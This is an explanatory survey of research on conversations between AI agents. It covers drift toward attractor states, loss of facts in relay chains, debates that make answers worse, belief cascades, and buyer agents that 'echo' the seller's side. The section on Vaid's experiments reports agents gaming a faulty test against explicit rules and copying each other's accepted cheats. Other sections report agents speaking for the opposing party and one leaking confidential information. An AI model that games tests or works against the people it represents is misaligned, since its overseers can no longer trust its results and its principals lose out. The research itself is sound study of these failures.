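Here *w*ₜ is the warmth of message *t*, *a* is the warmth a reply would have regardless of the message before it, and *r* measures how strongly the reply follows that message. If *a* is 0 and *r* is 1.05, each reply is 5% warmer than the last, and after 50 replies the conversation is more than 11 times as warm as at the start. If *a* is 1 and *r* is 0.8, warmth settles at *a* ÷ (1 − *r*) = 5, whatever its starting value. These numbers are invented, but a fairly small difference in how strongly models mirror each other could separate a pleasant chat from a spiral. Real text can't get warmer forever, so even a spiral has to level off.

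A second explanation is self-conditioning, in which a model may keep building on what it has already written, even without a partner. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the user sent only "hi", over and over, which gave the model no enthusiasm to amplify. The model's replies were confused for about seven turns. It then began inventing stories, fun facts or newsletters, which grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. In the end its replies shrank to an emoji or two, or just "hi".

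Neither explanation accounts for which subject the models converge on. Under either one, a conversation could just as easily end up on football or tax law, so something in the model must determine the subject.

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about where the positive tone, at least, comes from. Bian and colleagues simulated chatrooms with eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families, giving every agent a role and every room a topic. The agents' messages were more positive than those in two collections of human chats, and consecutive messages were more alike. Over the first 30 turns, the messages also became more similar to each other. Words from the first seven turns influenced the rest of the conversation more than they did among people, although two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek Reasoner,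 moved on from the opening topic more easily. They then examined the kind of data developers use to train models on human preferences. The preferred answers tended to be positive and repetitive, so a model may already tend to write that way when a conversation starts.

### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping had models from several companies debate 20 controversial topics. In each 20-turn debate, one agent supported a claim about the topic and the other opposed it. Some debates were between two copies of one model and others between different models.

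When a model debated a copy of itself, the early messages resembled those of other models, and the later ones moved toward a region of the embedding space typical of that model. The same happened when neither agent had a side to argue. The researchers repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and these ended in similar regions each time.

To measure how distinct these regions are, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score for each model *A*:

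*S*(*A*) = min over *B* ≠ *A* of *d*²(*A*, *B*) ÷ *W*(*A*)

*W*(*A*) measures how spread out the model's final messages are, as their average squared distance from their own centre. *d*²(*A*, *B*) is the average squared distance between a final message from *A* and one from *B*, and the formula uses the nearest other model as *B*. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign that the nearest model is farther away than the model's own spread.

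This is a weak test, because the score cannot fall below 1. The average squared distance between two groups equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. If two models both have final messages at 0 and 2 on a line, their endings are identical, yet *W* is 1 and *d*² is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2, so the score is 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Those four models' endings may still be distinguishable, since a widely spread group gets a low score when compared with a compact one. The repeated runs are better evidence for attractors than the score.

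When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than the final messages each model produced when debating a copy of itself. The effect varied widely by pair, from a 68.0% smaller gap for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to a very slightly larger one for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

The pull was also unequal. Let *s* be a model's ending with its own copy, *p* the partner's ending with *its* own copy, and *m* the model's ending when it debates the partner. Then the pull on the model is

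α = (*m* − *s*) · (*p* − *s*) ÷ |*p* − *s*|²

which is 0 if the model hasn't moved toward its partner and 1 if it has moved the whole way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average (0.266) and GPT-4.1 nano the highest (0.665). Most models also moved a long way sideways, so a mixed debate wasn't simply an average of the two models' habits.

Some of this pull is probably due to chance. If *s* lands unusually far from the partner's ending, the model will seem to have moved toward its partner even if the partner had no effect. But the researchers also found changes that a reader could recognise. According to a judge model's ratings, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did when talking to its own copy, and its partners did this more when they debated Haiku. Flattery spread in a similar way from GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite.

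In the hotel example, the manner of the traveller's agent may therefore depend on which model the hotel uses, and testing her agent against a copy of itself would not reveal that.

Agents with similar styles did not always agree, since Grok agents kept their positions even as their messages grew more alike. But GPT agents that had to oppose a claim sometimes became more supportive of it, which is a mild loss of their assigned role.

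### A thousand rounds with no topic

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies much longer conversations. Three copies of a model talked to each other with no assigned topic, task or reward. Each agent could see the recent messages and retrieve older ones from a memory store. The researchers did 15 runs of 1,000 rounds each, three for each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

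Kong and colleagues computed an embedding for each ten-round block of every run. The distance from the opening block rose at first and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. The vocabulary grew throughout. They call this semantic collapse, in which the range of meanings narrows while new words continue to appear.

These two curves alone don't prove a collapse, because a running count of different words can't go down, and a conversation could stay at a constant distance from its opening while covering many subjects. The researchers also used the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct meanings in a set of messages, as a share of the number of messages. Ten identical messages would score 0.1 and ten unrelated ones would score 1. The score fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the runs (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038), so the narrowing seems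 real but small.

The difference from human conversation was much larger. Kong and colleagues compared the models with Reddit threads of the same length on the same topics. The Reddit threads scored 0.313 higher on the Vendi measure and moved 0.140 farther from their openings. So the models' conversations were probably narrow from early on and became only a little narrower. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because people on Reddit bring in news and experiences from outside, while three copies of one model have only the transcript and what they learned in training.

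### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds with three repeats. Some changed settings such as message length, prompt wording, memory, or temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Others mixed different models, added or removed agents, ran the agents on different software, or inserted random disturbances every 30 rounds. The researchers also tried versions of models with fewer safety restrictions, adjusted a model internally to make it less sycophantic, and trained a model with rewards for variety.

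None of these reliably produced a wider range of coherent meanings. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, but its average distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for variety made separate runs differ from each other, but when researchers read the transcripts, they found each run repeating its own nonsense.

The internal adjustment reduced measured sycophancy by 58%, but the conversations levelled off as before. This is some evidence against the idea that models converge because they are too agreeable, though with only three runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

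In the most informative variation, a single agent kept reading and extending its own output. Its text moved away from the opening until the distance levelled off, much as in the group conversations, so this pattern doesn't require a partner. But its vocabulary stayed small. Talking to other copies seems to have added new words without much new meaning, which could make a long agent conversation look more varied than it is.

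Kong and colleagues suggest that when models keep reading their own output, common themes become more likely with each message and rare ones disappear. Words that were rare at the start of the runs did tend to disappear, though some of this would happen in any long text.

Kong and colleagues also looked in Llama 3 8B for copying attention heads, parts of the model that find an earlier passage similar to the current one and promote whatever followed it. In 759 cases of such copying, the copied continuation was the model's top prediction 61.1% of the time, and the tendency grew slightly stronger as the conversation went on. This fits the self-conditioning explanation, but the evidence comes from one small model, and they present it only as a possible explanation.

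The style that conversations converge on depends partly on the model. In a comparison of four models, messages from all four contained more questions as the conversation went on, but GPT-5.6 Luna's messages became more detached while the other three models' became warmer. A classifier could still identify which model had produced the late messages. Ko and Geiping also found that different models' conversations end differently.

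### Drift that levels off

Dongre and colleagues looked for drift in conversations with a goal, and their results are more reassuring. Their measure, *D*ₜ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from GPT-4.1's next-word probabilities at turn *t*, and they described how this gap changes from one turn to the next:

*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The term *g* is the gap's systematic tendency to grow or shrink, ηₜ is random noise of limited size, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. If a large gap tends to shrink and a small one tends to grow, the gap hovers around a level *D**, where the expected change is zero. A reminder lowers that level.

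Dongre and colleagues used an eight-turn writing task as well as simulated shop and airline customers. The model had to summarise a passage in three formal bullet points within a word limit, while the user kept asking for things that conflicted with those rules, such as a personal anecdote. The gap went up and down but did not keep growing. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the word limit for two turns, then met it again after a reminder.

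In the customer conversations, reminders reduced the average gap by 6–12% for the three models tested. A judge model's ratings of how well the simulated customers kept to their goals and profiles rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5. Simply repeating the goal was useful, although 3.4 is still well below the maximum rating.

The equation has less support. To estimate the resting level, the researchers fitted a straight line, change = *a* + *bD*, which gives *D** = −*a* ÷ *b*. They read a negative *b* as evidence of a force pulling the gap back toward *D**. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, *b* was −1.05 and the line accounted for 49% of the variation. But a gap that merely scattered at random around a constant average would also give a *b* of about −1 and a line that accounted for about half of the variation, so the fit can't show that anything is pulling the gap back.

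Some of the fitted values are also odd. The resting level for the 70B model *rose* with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. For the 8B model with reminders, *b* was −2.44, a slope so steep that under the equation the gap would swing more widely each turn and never settle. The drop in the 8B model's estimated resting level is therefore poor evidence that reminders work, and the average gaps and ratings are better evidence.

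### Simulated societies that start out wrong

A conversation can be stable and still be wrong from the beginning. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built a simulated society of 1,238 agents based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each agent received a respondent's background and values, plus a randomly chosen style of arguing. The values came from two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival (roughly, putting security first) to self-expression.

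The agents discussed topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. Each had about six conversations with different partners and carried a summary of every conversation into the next. A judge model then rated the values the agents had expressed.

| Model | Clearly expressed the assigned values in the first two conversations | Changed later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
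| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

More than half of the agents failed at the start and few changed afterwards, but the society as a whole was still badly distorted. According to the survey data, 10.3% of the agents belonged in the group with both traditional and survival values. By the end, the judge placed 18.4% of GPT-4o's agents, 37.2% of Gemini's and 39.2% of Gemma's in that group. Many of the extra members were supposed to be balanced on the second scale.

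In a smaller test with 82 agents, Atif and colleagues removed the personal backgrounds and kept only the values. GPT-4o's success rate rose to 71% and Gemini's to 68.3%. The models had probably been relying on assumptions about traits such as a farmer's age or religion and giving less weight to the values in the instructions. Something similar could happen if a traveller's agent is given many details about her but only one line about her budget.

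The low rate of later change does not rule out rapid drift. The researchers compared an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. Conversations averaged about ten turns, so an agent that started with the right values and lost them by turn 8 could count as having failed from the outset. Opus 4 entered its mystical phase within 30 turns, and Ko and Geiping's debates lasted 20. Drift that fast could easily be counted as part of what Atif and colleagues call the initial failure.

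### Whether the findings conflict

The studies measure the later messages against different things:

| Study | Point of comparison | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and Geiping | Other models' endings | 20 turns | Endings depend on the model and its partner |
| Kong and colleagues | The conversation's own opening, and Reddit | 200–1,000 rounds | Meanings level off in a narrow range |
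| Dongre and colleagues | GPT-4.1's probabilities | About 10 turns | The gap levels off, and reminders reduce it |
| Atif and colleagues | Assigned values | About six conversations | Most errors are there early |

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from these choices. Kong and colleagues treat staying close to the opening as a failure because they want to know whether models can explore. In a hotel booking, staying close to the opening request is the goal. A reminder that brought the traveller's agent back to Friday night and free cancellation would make the conversation less diverse but more useful. So one study's finding that reminders helped doesn't contradict another's finding that 13 attempts to increase variety failed.

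A gap that levels off is also compatible with an attractor. Two copies of Opus 4 exchanging emoji, for example, have reached a very stable state. Dongre and colleagues show that a gap can stop growing, but whether the conversation is still good depends on where the gap stops. Their measure would also miss an attractor that GPT-4.1 shared.

The evidence on long conversations with a goal has a gap. Dongre and colleagues' runs were too short to show what happens by turn 200. Kong and colleagues' runs were long enough, but the researchers measured the range of meanings, and the conversations had no correct price or date to check.

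### From free chat to working agents

The free conversations are probably a poor guide to an ordinary booking. A booking has a natural end, and each search of the hotel's rooms adds information that neither model wrote. When Opus 4 could end its free conversations, it did so after about seven turns, and the agents in the Salesforce hotel simulation could also end theirs. Even if the traveller's model has a strong attractor, the agents may book the room before the conversation reaches it.

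A goal gives only partial protection, though. The 13% of audits that reached the bliss state all involved a task or role, so models with work to do can also behave this way. That figure comes from one older model in unusual tests and isn't an estimate for shopping agents. Ko and Geiping's agents still took on some of their partners' habits when they had a topic and a side to argue. Kong and colleagues' prompt asking for structured coordination did not reliably widen the conversation.

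The risk looks greatest for agents that keep running after their work is done, such as shop agents that chat overnight. Much like two models in a free conversation, they get no new information and have no way to stop. More capable models may not avoid the problem. Kong and colleagues tested ten models, including three frontier models, and found no evidence that semantic collapse weakened with ability.

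A developer can't easily predict which attractor a new model will have, since Claude's attractor changed within about a year. But the developer can let agents end a conversation, limit the number of turns, and restate the goal as it goes on. Letting agents leave has the most direct evidence of preventing the mystical ending, and there is some evidence that reminders help in conversations with a goal. Neither measure would correct an agent that had misunderstood the traveller's instructions from its first message.

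## Relay experiments: what happens to facts and beliefs as agents pass them on

The traveller's agent in the hotel example can always read her instructions. Many systems instead split a job among several agents. One might interpret her request, a second search for hotels and a third negotiate, each working from what the previous agent wrote. If the first agent leaves out "free cancellation", the third may negotiate without that requirement.

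### How small losses compound

Suppose each detail has a 0.97 probability of surviving each hand-off, independently of other details and hand-offs. The probability that it survives *n* hand-offs is then 0.97ⁿ, which is 0.859 for 5 hand-offs, 0.737 for 10 and 0.544 for 20. Four details passing through five hand-offs can be lost at 20 points, so all four survive only 54% of the time.

Real errors are not independent, partly because some details are harder to keep than others. Suppose half the details always survive and the other half survive each hand-off with probability 0.94. The average survival rate at the first hand-off is still 0.97, but after 20 hand-offs 65% of the details remain, compared with 54% if every detail had the same 0.97 chance each time. Losses slow as the fragile details run out. Other dependencies make errors worse, as when one error leads to another in Sinha and colleagues'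 running-total test. Agents built on the same model may also share weaknesses, so one may miss another's mistake.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how losses build up in practice. A model made a complex edit to a real document, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category, and then the same model had to undo the edit in a new session. Two perfect edits would restore the original, so the researchers scored each result from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the original. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, with 20 edits in a row. The third column below shows where each model would have ended if it had kept losing content at its initial rate.

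| Model | After 2 edits | After 20, at the initial rate | After 20, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39.4 | 64.1 |

All four did better than the simple formula predicts, which fits the idea that fragile content is lost first. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score at the start but finished 16 points apart, so a short test would have poorly predicted how they did over a long chain. The damage came more from a few severe errors than from gradual loss, and 17 of the 19 models handled Python code almost without loss.

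### Copying, translating and rewriting

The formula also doesn't predict what a damaged detail turns into. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In the original version of one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load fell on a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100 rounds, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock. The number 50,000 survived every round, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout. In a booking, "$60" could likewise change from the most the traveller will pay to the price she is offering.

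Translation chains through French, German or Dutch lost relatively little, and chains through Thai lost the most. When two models took turns and every round passed through both French and Thai, a judge model rated only 6.3% of the text's claims as matching the original after ten rounds. After 100 rounds the figure was 4%, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that stricter instructions to preserve every detail kept more of the facts. Removing almost all randomness in word choice (a temperature close to zero) also helped. Accuracy in a French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, probably because the model had reached a wording that translated back into itself. Rewording the text in English distorted it too, even without translation.

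These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones copy much better. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed work briefings containing twelve invented facts through six agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's version. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format, whereas losing 3% at each hand-off would have left 83%. All of them survived when Zeng asked for ordinary prose that conveyed every fact and kept names, numbers and codes exactly as they were.

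A 1.5-billion-parameter model kept only 61–82% of the facts, and the format made a large difference. The model lost 20% of the facts at the first step, when it converted the briefing into JSON, a structured format with labelled fields. After that it lost only 4.7 points more, compared with 21.8 points for free prose, perhaps because each fact had a fixed place in the JSON.

Zeng then replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains. The wrong name remained at the end of 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message contradicted it, so later agents could not have detected the error. A model that copies accurately also copies errors, so a stronger model would presumably preserve a wrong name even more reliably.

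### Summaries of summaries

Agents often pass on a summary because the full history is too long. Liu (2026) tested what gets lost in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. In the basic version, eight agents each played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. The rules of every game fit within that limit.

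Liu varied what the writer of the note and the next player could see. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most by relying on notes, its average scores in the last four rounds, out of 5, were:

| What the next player had | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
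| Its own memory of every round, with no change of player | 4.24 |

Changing the player did no harm, shortening the record once did some, and writing each note from the last one did the most. Liu explains that some rules become clear only when a player compares several rounds. A writer who has seen one round doesn't know which observations will matter later, and anything left out is lost to everyone who follows. Writers kept a correct statement from the previous note 89% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 16% of the time.

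Liu picked those ten games for their large losses, so they exaggerate the benefit. Across all 56 games, letting the writer see the full record raised the score from 3.77 to 4.16, which still closed more than half of the gap to the 4.41 scored by a single player with a full memory. Telling writers to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, helped much less. Giving every agent the traveller's original request along with the latest summary would probably be safer than asking for better summaries.

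### When later agents remove errors

An agent can also improve what it receives. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into separate claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more unsupported or false claims.

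In the three-agent chains, the score improved at both steps, falling from 0.422 to about 0.35 and then to 0.272. Factual accuracy, a separate measure, slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19.4% became less wrong, 7.3% got worse, and 11.4% disappeared. Some of the improvement therefore came from agents saying less, and they dropped some true details too.

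In the main experiment, the averages for each model exactly match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first and Llama 3 70B always third. The score may have fallen only because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. When GPT-5.3 went last in a smaller comparison of different orders, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.417 it got on its own, and its accuracy was about the same. Seeing other answers first therefore appears to have helped.

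It's less clear how much the score means. The score depends partly on how close a claim's embedding is to those of a list of reference facts, and embeddings handle negation poorly. A true claim that isn't on the list can also lower an answer's score.

A single model that could look up documents had a worse hallucination score (0.352) than the three-agent chain but higher accuracy (0.815). Elsewhere the paper gives its accuracy as 0.798, still the highest in that comparison. For getting facts right, looking them up worked better than adding two more agents.

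### Debates that make answers worse

Agents can also work on an answer together. In a multi-agent debate, several agents discuss a problem and revise a shared solution. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had three agents, all based on Llama 3.1 70B but with different expert roles, debate problems from ten datasets for seven turns. The agents voted on a solution at every turn, which let the researchers follow its quality. If *M*ᵣ is the solution's score at turn *r*, the change is

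*F*ᵣ = *M*ᵣ − *M*ᵣ₋₁

and adding up these changes shows whether the debate helped. Becker and colleagues call a net loss problem drift.

| Task | Better after turn 7 than turn 1 | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no strategy questions | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| Professional knowledge questions | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Following exact instructions | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Summarising news | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| Translation | 13.2% | 69.9% |

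More debates got worse than got better on all ten datasets, including the five not shown here. On the question-answering tasks, though, the quality of most debates changed little. The high rates for summaries and translations may partly reflect harmless changes of wording, which can lower the score because the researchers measured similarity to a reference text.

Problem drift can happen even when agents stay on topic. Eight people read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and could mark more than one fault in each. The most common fault was a lack of progress, in 60 excerpts, followed by poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43. Only 35 went off topic or failed to follow the instructions. Often the agents had already agreed on a good answer but had to keep talking, and they spoiled it with small changes. Claude Opus 4's free conversations had a similar problem.

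The share of drifting debates that recovered ranged from 8.5% in translation to 45.4% in questions about ethics. On the professional knowledge questions, redoing a bad turn reduced the number of drifting debates from 49 to about 36 out of 373, but the researchers used the correct answers to identify the bad turns. A judge built on the same model as the debaters was much less helpful. Only 15% of its alarms were right, and it missed 43% of the drifting cases. Combining that judge with a second attempt still reduced the average loss over seven turns from 4.65 to 2.59 percentage points.

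The more reliable improvements drew on something beyond the latest message, such as the full record in Liu's games, a set of documents in the hallucination study, or the correct answers in the debates. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) similarly reports that systems with a step for verifying work contained errors better than systems whose agents worked independently. It divides a multi-agent system's error rate by that of a single agent, so a result above 1 means that the extra agents added errors. The evidence is strongest for access to the original, because only Liu tested it while changing nothing else. In the hallucination chains, however, agents sometimes removed errors using just the question and each other's answers.

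### How opinions spread through a network

Opinions have no correct original to compare with. In *When Agents Meet*, a Salesforce blog post from December, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a single persuasive agent shifted whole networks of other agents in 4,400 simulations, and that agents admitted a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of messages.

These claims come from *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026). The researchers copied who follows whom in five groups of 18 to 42 Twitter accounts and put an agent in each account's place. In each run, either one agent argued for a policy statement or two agents argued opposite sides, while the others could post, comment, like or repost for ten rounds. The researchers used 55 statements and four models, and ran each combination of group, setup, statement and model twice, for a total of 4,400 runs.

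After each round, every agent that wasn't a persuader answered a seven-option question about the statement. The researchers used the probability *p*ₖ that the model gave to each option *k* to calculate a belief score:

*b* = Σ *p*ₖ(*k* − 1) ÷ 6

The score ranges from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. An agent that split its probability evenly between options 4 and 5 would score 0.583.

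With one persuader, 69–83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.1 toward its position, compared with 22–52% in the densest network. With two opposing persuaders, 57.8% of GPT-4o agents started out neutral and swung back and forth, about three times the share with one, so the second persuader did not simply cancel out the first.

It's harder to show that the persuaders' messages caused the movement. With two persuaders, each additional post an agent saw from one of them was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 toward that persuader's side. That is tiny, but an agent saw about 50 posts from each side. Posts passed on by other agents usually had a smaller effect. With only one persuader, the estimated effect of a post was close to zero, and its direction varied by model. Every run had at least one persuader, so there is no baseline for how far the agents would have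 moved without one. The simulated chatrooms of Bian and colleagues leaned positive even with nobody trying to persuade anyone. The claim that one agent shifted entire networks therefore has weaker support than the results with two persuaders.

The 0.2% figure also omits messages that softened the agent's position. The paper counts outright reversals in 0.18% of messages and softening in another 12.4%, so about one message in eight gave some sign of movement. The agents weren't told to announce a change of mind, so those that didn't mention one weren't necessarily hiding it. Reading the messages would still miss much of the change. But the "internal probes" that the blog post mentions were only the seven-option question, so a company could ask its own agent a similar question before letting it buy anything.

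### How cheating spreads

Habits can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The rules prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

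Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's code, with each piece labeled as accepted or not. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. The cause was a sentence telling the agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68. Once the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

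An accepted cheat shows other agents a method that works and suggests that it is allowed. Both affect copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file went on to cheat. Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading while other agents could still read them. Vaid did not test whether deleting them would stop the spread.

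Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see its six neighbours' code without any labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In another test, seeing six honest teammates fail also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%, so seeing honest work repeatedly rejected can encourage cheating too.

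Warnings from honest agents worked best early. In the networks, they kept cheating to 12% instead of 30%. In a team, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% did after the same warning when it was labeled "accepted".

The habit of cheating mostly stayed in the conversation where it began. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated.

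The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the models may rank differently elsewhere. All the tasks were also programming problems with a broken test, which is an unusually strong temptation to cheat.

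Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. None of the experiments tried this, but it addresses the original problem, that cheats passed the visible tests. For a hotel booking, the visible test might be whether the hotel confirmed the room. A $65 booking would pass despite the traveller's $60 limit, and other agents could then see it listed as a success in a shared log. Checking the price against the limit before logging the booking would prevent that.

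## Role experiments: agents that take the other side's part

An agent can pick up its partner's role as well as its habits. After some haggling, a traveller's agent may start to write as though it worked for the hotel, or even decide as the hotel would. Researchers call this echoing. Echoing differs from settling into an attractor, because two agents can come to sound alike while each still pursues its own side's interests. The 2023 paper on CAMEL, a system for role-playing between models, had already reported "role flipping". In November 2025, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce published a much larger study of how often echoing happens.

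### Private goals on each side

The study covered hotel bookings, car sales, supply purchases and medical consultations. On the customer's side, the researchers used 22 set-ups of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, counting each level of reasoning effort separately. On the seller's side, they used three models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 66 pairings produced more than 2,500 conversations, or about 38 each. Most conversations ended before either agent reached the limit of 12 turns.

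The private scoring rules in the hotel setting covered more than price. The customer's agent gained a point for every dollar under its $150 budget and lost a point for every dollar over. It also gained 5 points for Wi-Fi, which the customer required, and 3 points each for breakfast and late checkout, which were optional. The hotel's agent gained 10 points for completing a booking, a tenth of a point for every dollar of profit, and a few more for selling better beds and extras. The two rules conflict on price, but both agents can gain from a late checkout.

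### A customer's agent that sounds like the hotel

In one conversation, the hotel's agent (GPT-4o) offered to add late checkout to a $140 room for another $20. The customer's agent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) replied that it had saved the offer "for you", read back the room details, and asked if there was "anything else I can assist you with today". It never plainly accepted the price, but the hotel's agent booked the room at $160.

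In another conversation, GPT-5 played the hotel and Gemini 2.5 Pro the customer. The customer's agent took a room for $140 with breakfast and late checkout, and gave the name John Smith. After the hotel's agent confirmed the booking, the customer's agent confirmed it again, as if it were the hotel. "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" it wrote, and later, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

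Both conversations count as echoing, but the customer's results differed greatly. If both runs used the scoring rule above, the $160 booking was worth −2 points (−10 for the price, +5 for Wi-Fi and +3 for late checkout). The same room without late checkout would have been worth 15 points. Mr. Smith's booking was worth 21 points, and the echoing began only after the hotel had confirmed it.

Echoing can even help the customer. A car dealer's agent quoted $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent replied as if it were the dealer, saying it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent agreed, which saved the buyer $1,000. In another conversation, a supplier's agent had no details on some battery cells, and the purchasing agent wrote a sales proposal itself, offering 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

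Shekkizhar and colleagues did not compare prices in conversations with and without echoing, so their study can't show how much money echoing costs on average. Agents can also lose money by bargaining badly while staying in role.

### How often it happened

Echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70% depending on the customer's model. They also varied by setting:

| Customer's model | Rate in the three kinds of purchase |
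|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o | 58% cars, 25% hotels, 17% supplies |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

The small Llama models did better than several much larger ones, so size doesn't explain the differences. Reasoning models echoed only slightly less often than other models (in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7%), and the rate was almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

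Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Part of this difference may come from the experimental design, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer, never played a seller. But GPT-4o, which the researchers describe as a reliable seller, echoed in 58% of its conversations as a car buyer, so the role seems to matter too.

In the medical setting, only some models echoed: GPT-5 in 2% of conversations, the Gemini models in 15–18%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 30%. In one case, the patient's agent started interpreting the patient's blood sugar readings as a doctor would. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's authority keeps the agents in their roles, but this can't be true for every model, since Llama 3.1 8B echoed more often here than in the purchases.

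Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that averaged 9.6 turns, so it often started near the end, when agents confirm details and thank each other. Much of it may come too late to change the price, as it did with Mr. Smith. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it was usually earlier, around turn 3 or 4. Conversations without echoing were shorter, averaging 8.7 turns, but echoing may not have caused the difference, because a longer conversation gives an agent more chances to start echoing.

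### Why sales figures miss it

About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. A company tracking its sales would have counted each case of echoing as a success, so an agent that completes 93% of its bookings may still be speaking for the wrong side in many of them. Because the researchers didn't check the conversations that ended without a deal, the study can't show whether echoing makes a deal more or less likely.

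*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, has a similar example that doesn't involve echoing. Agents for a customer and a vendor settled a dispute over poor service. Both filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct, because it had revealed confidential information about what caused the failure.

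### How reliable the counts are

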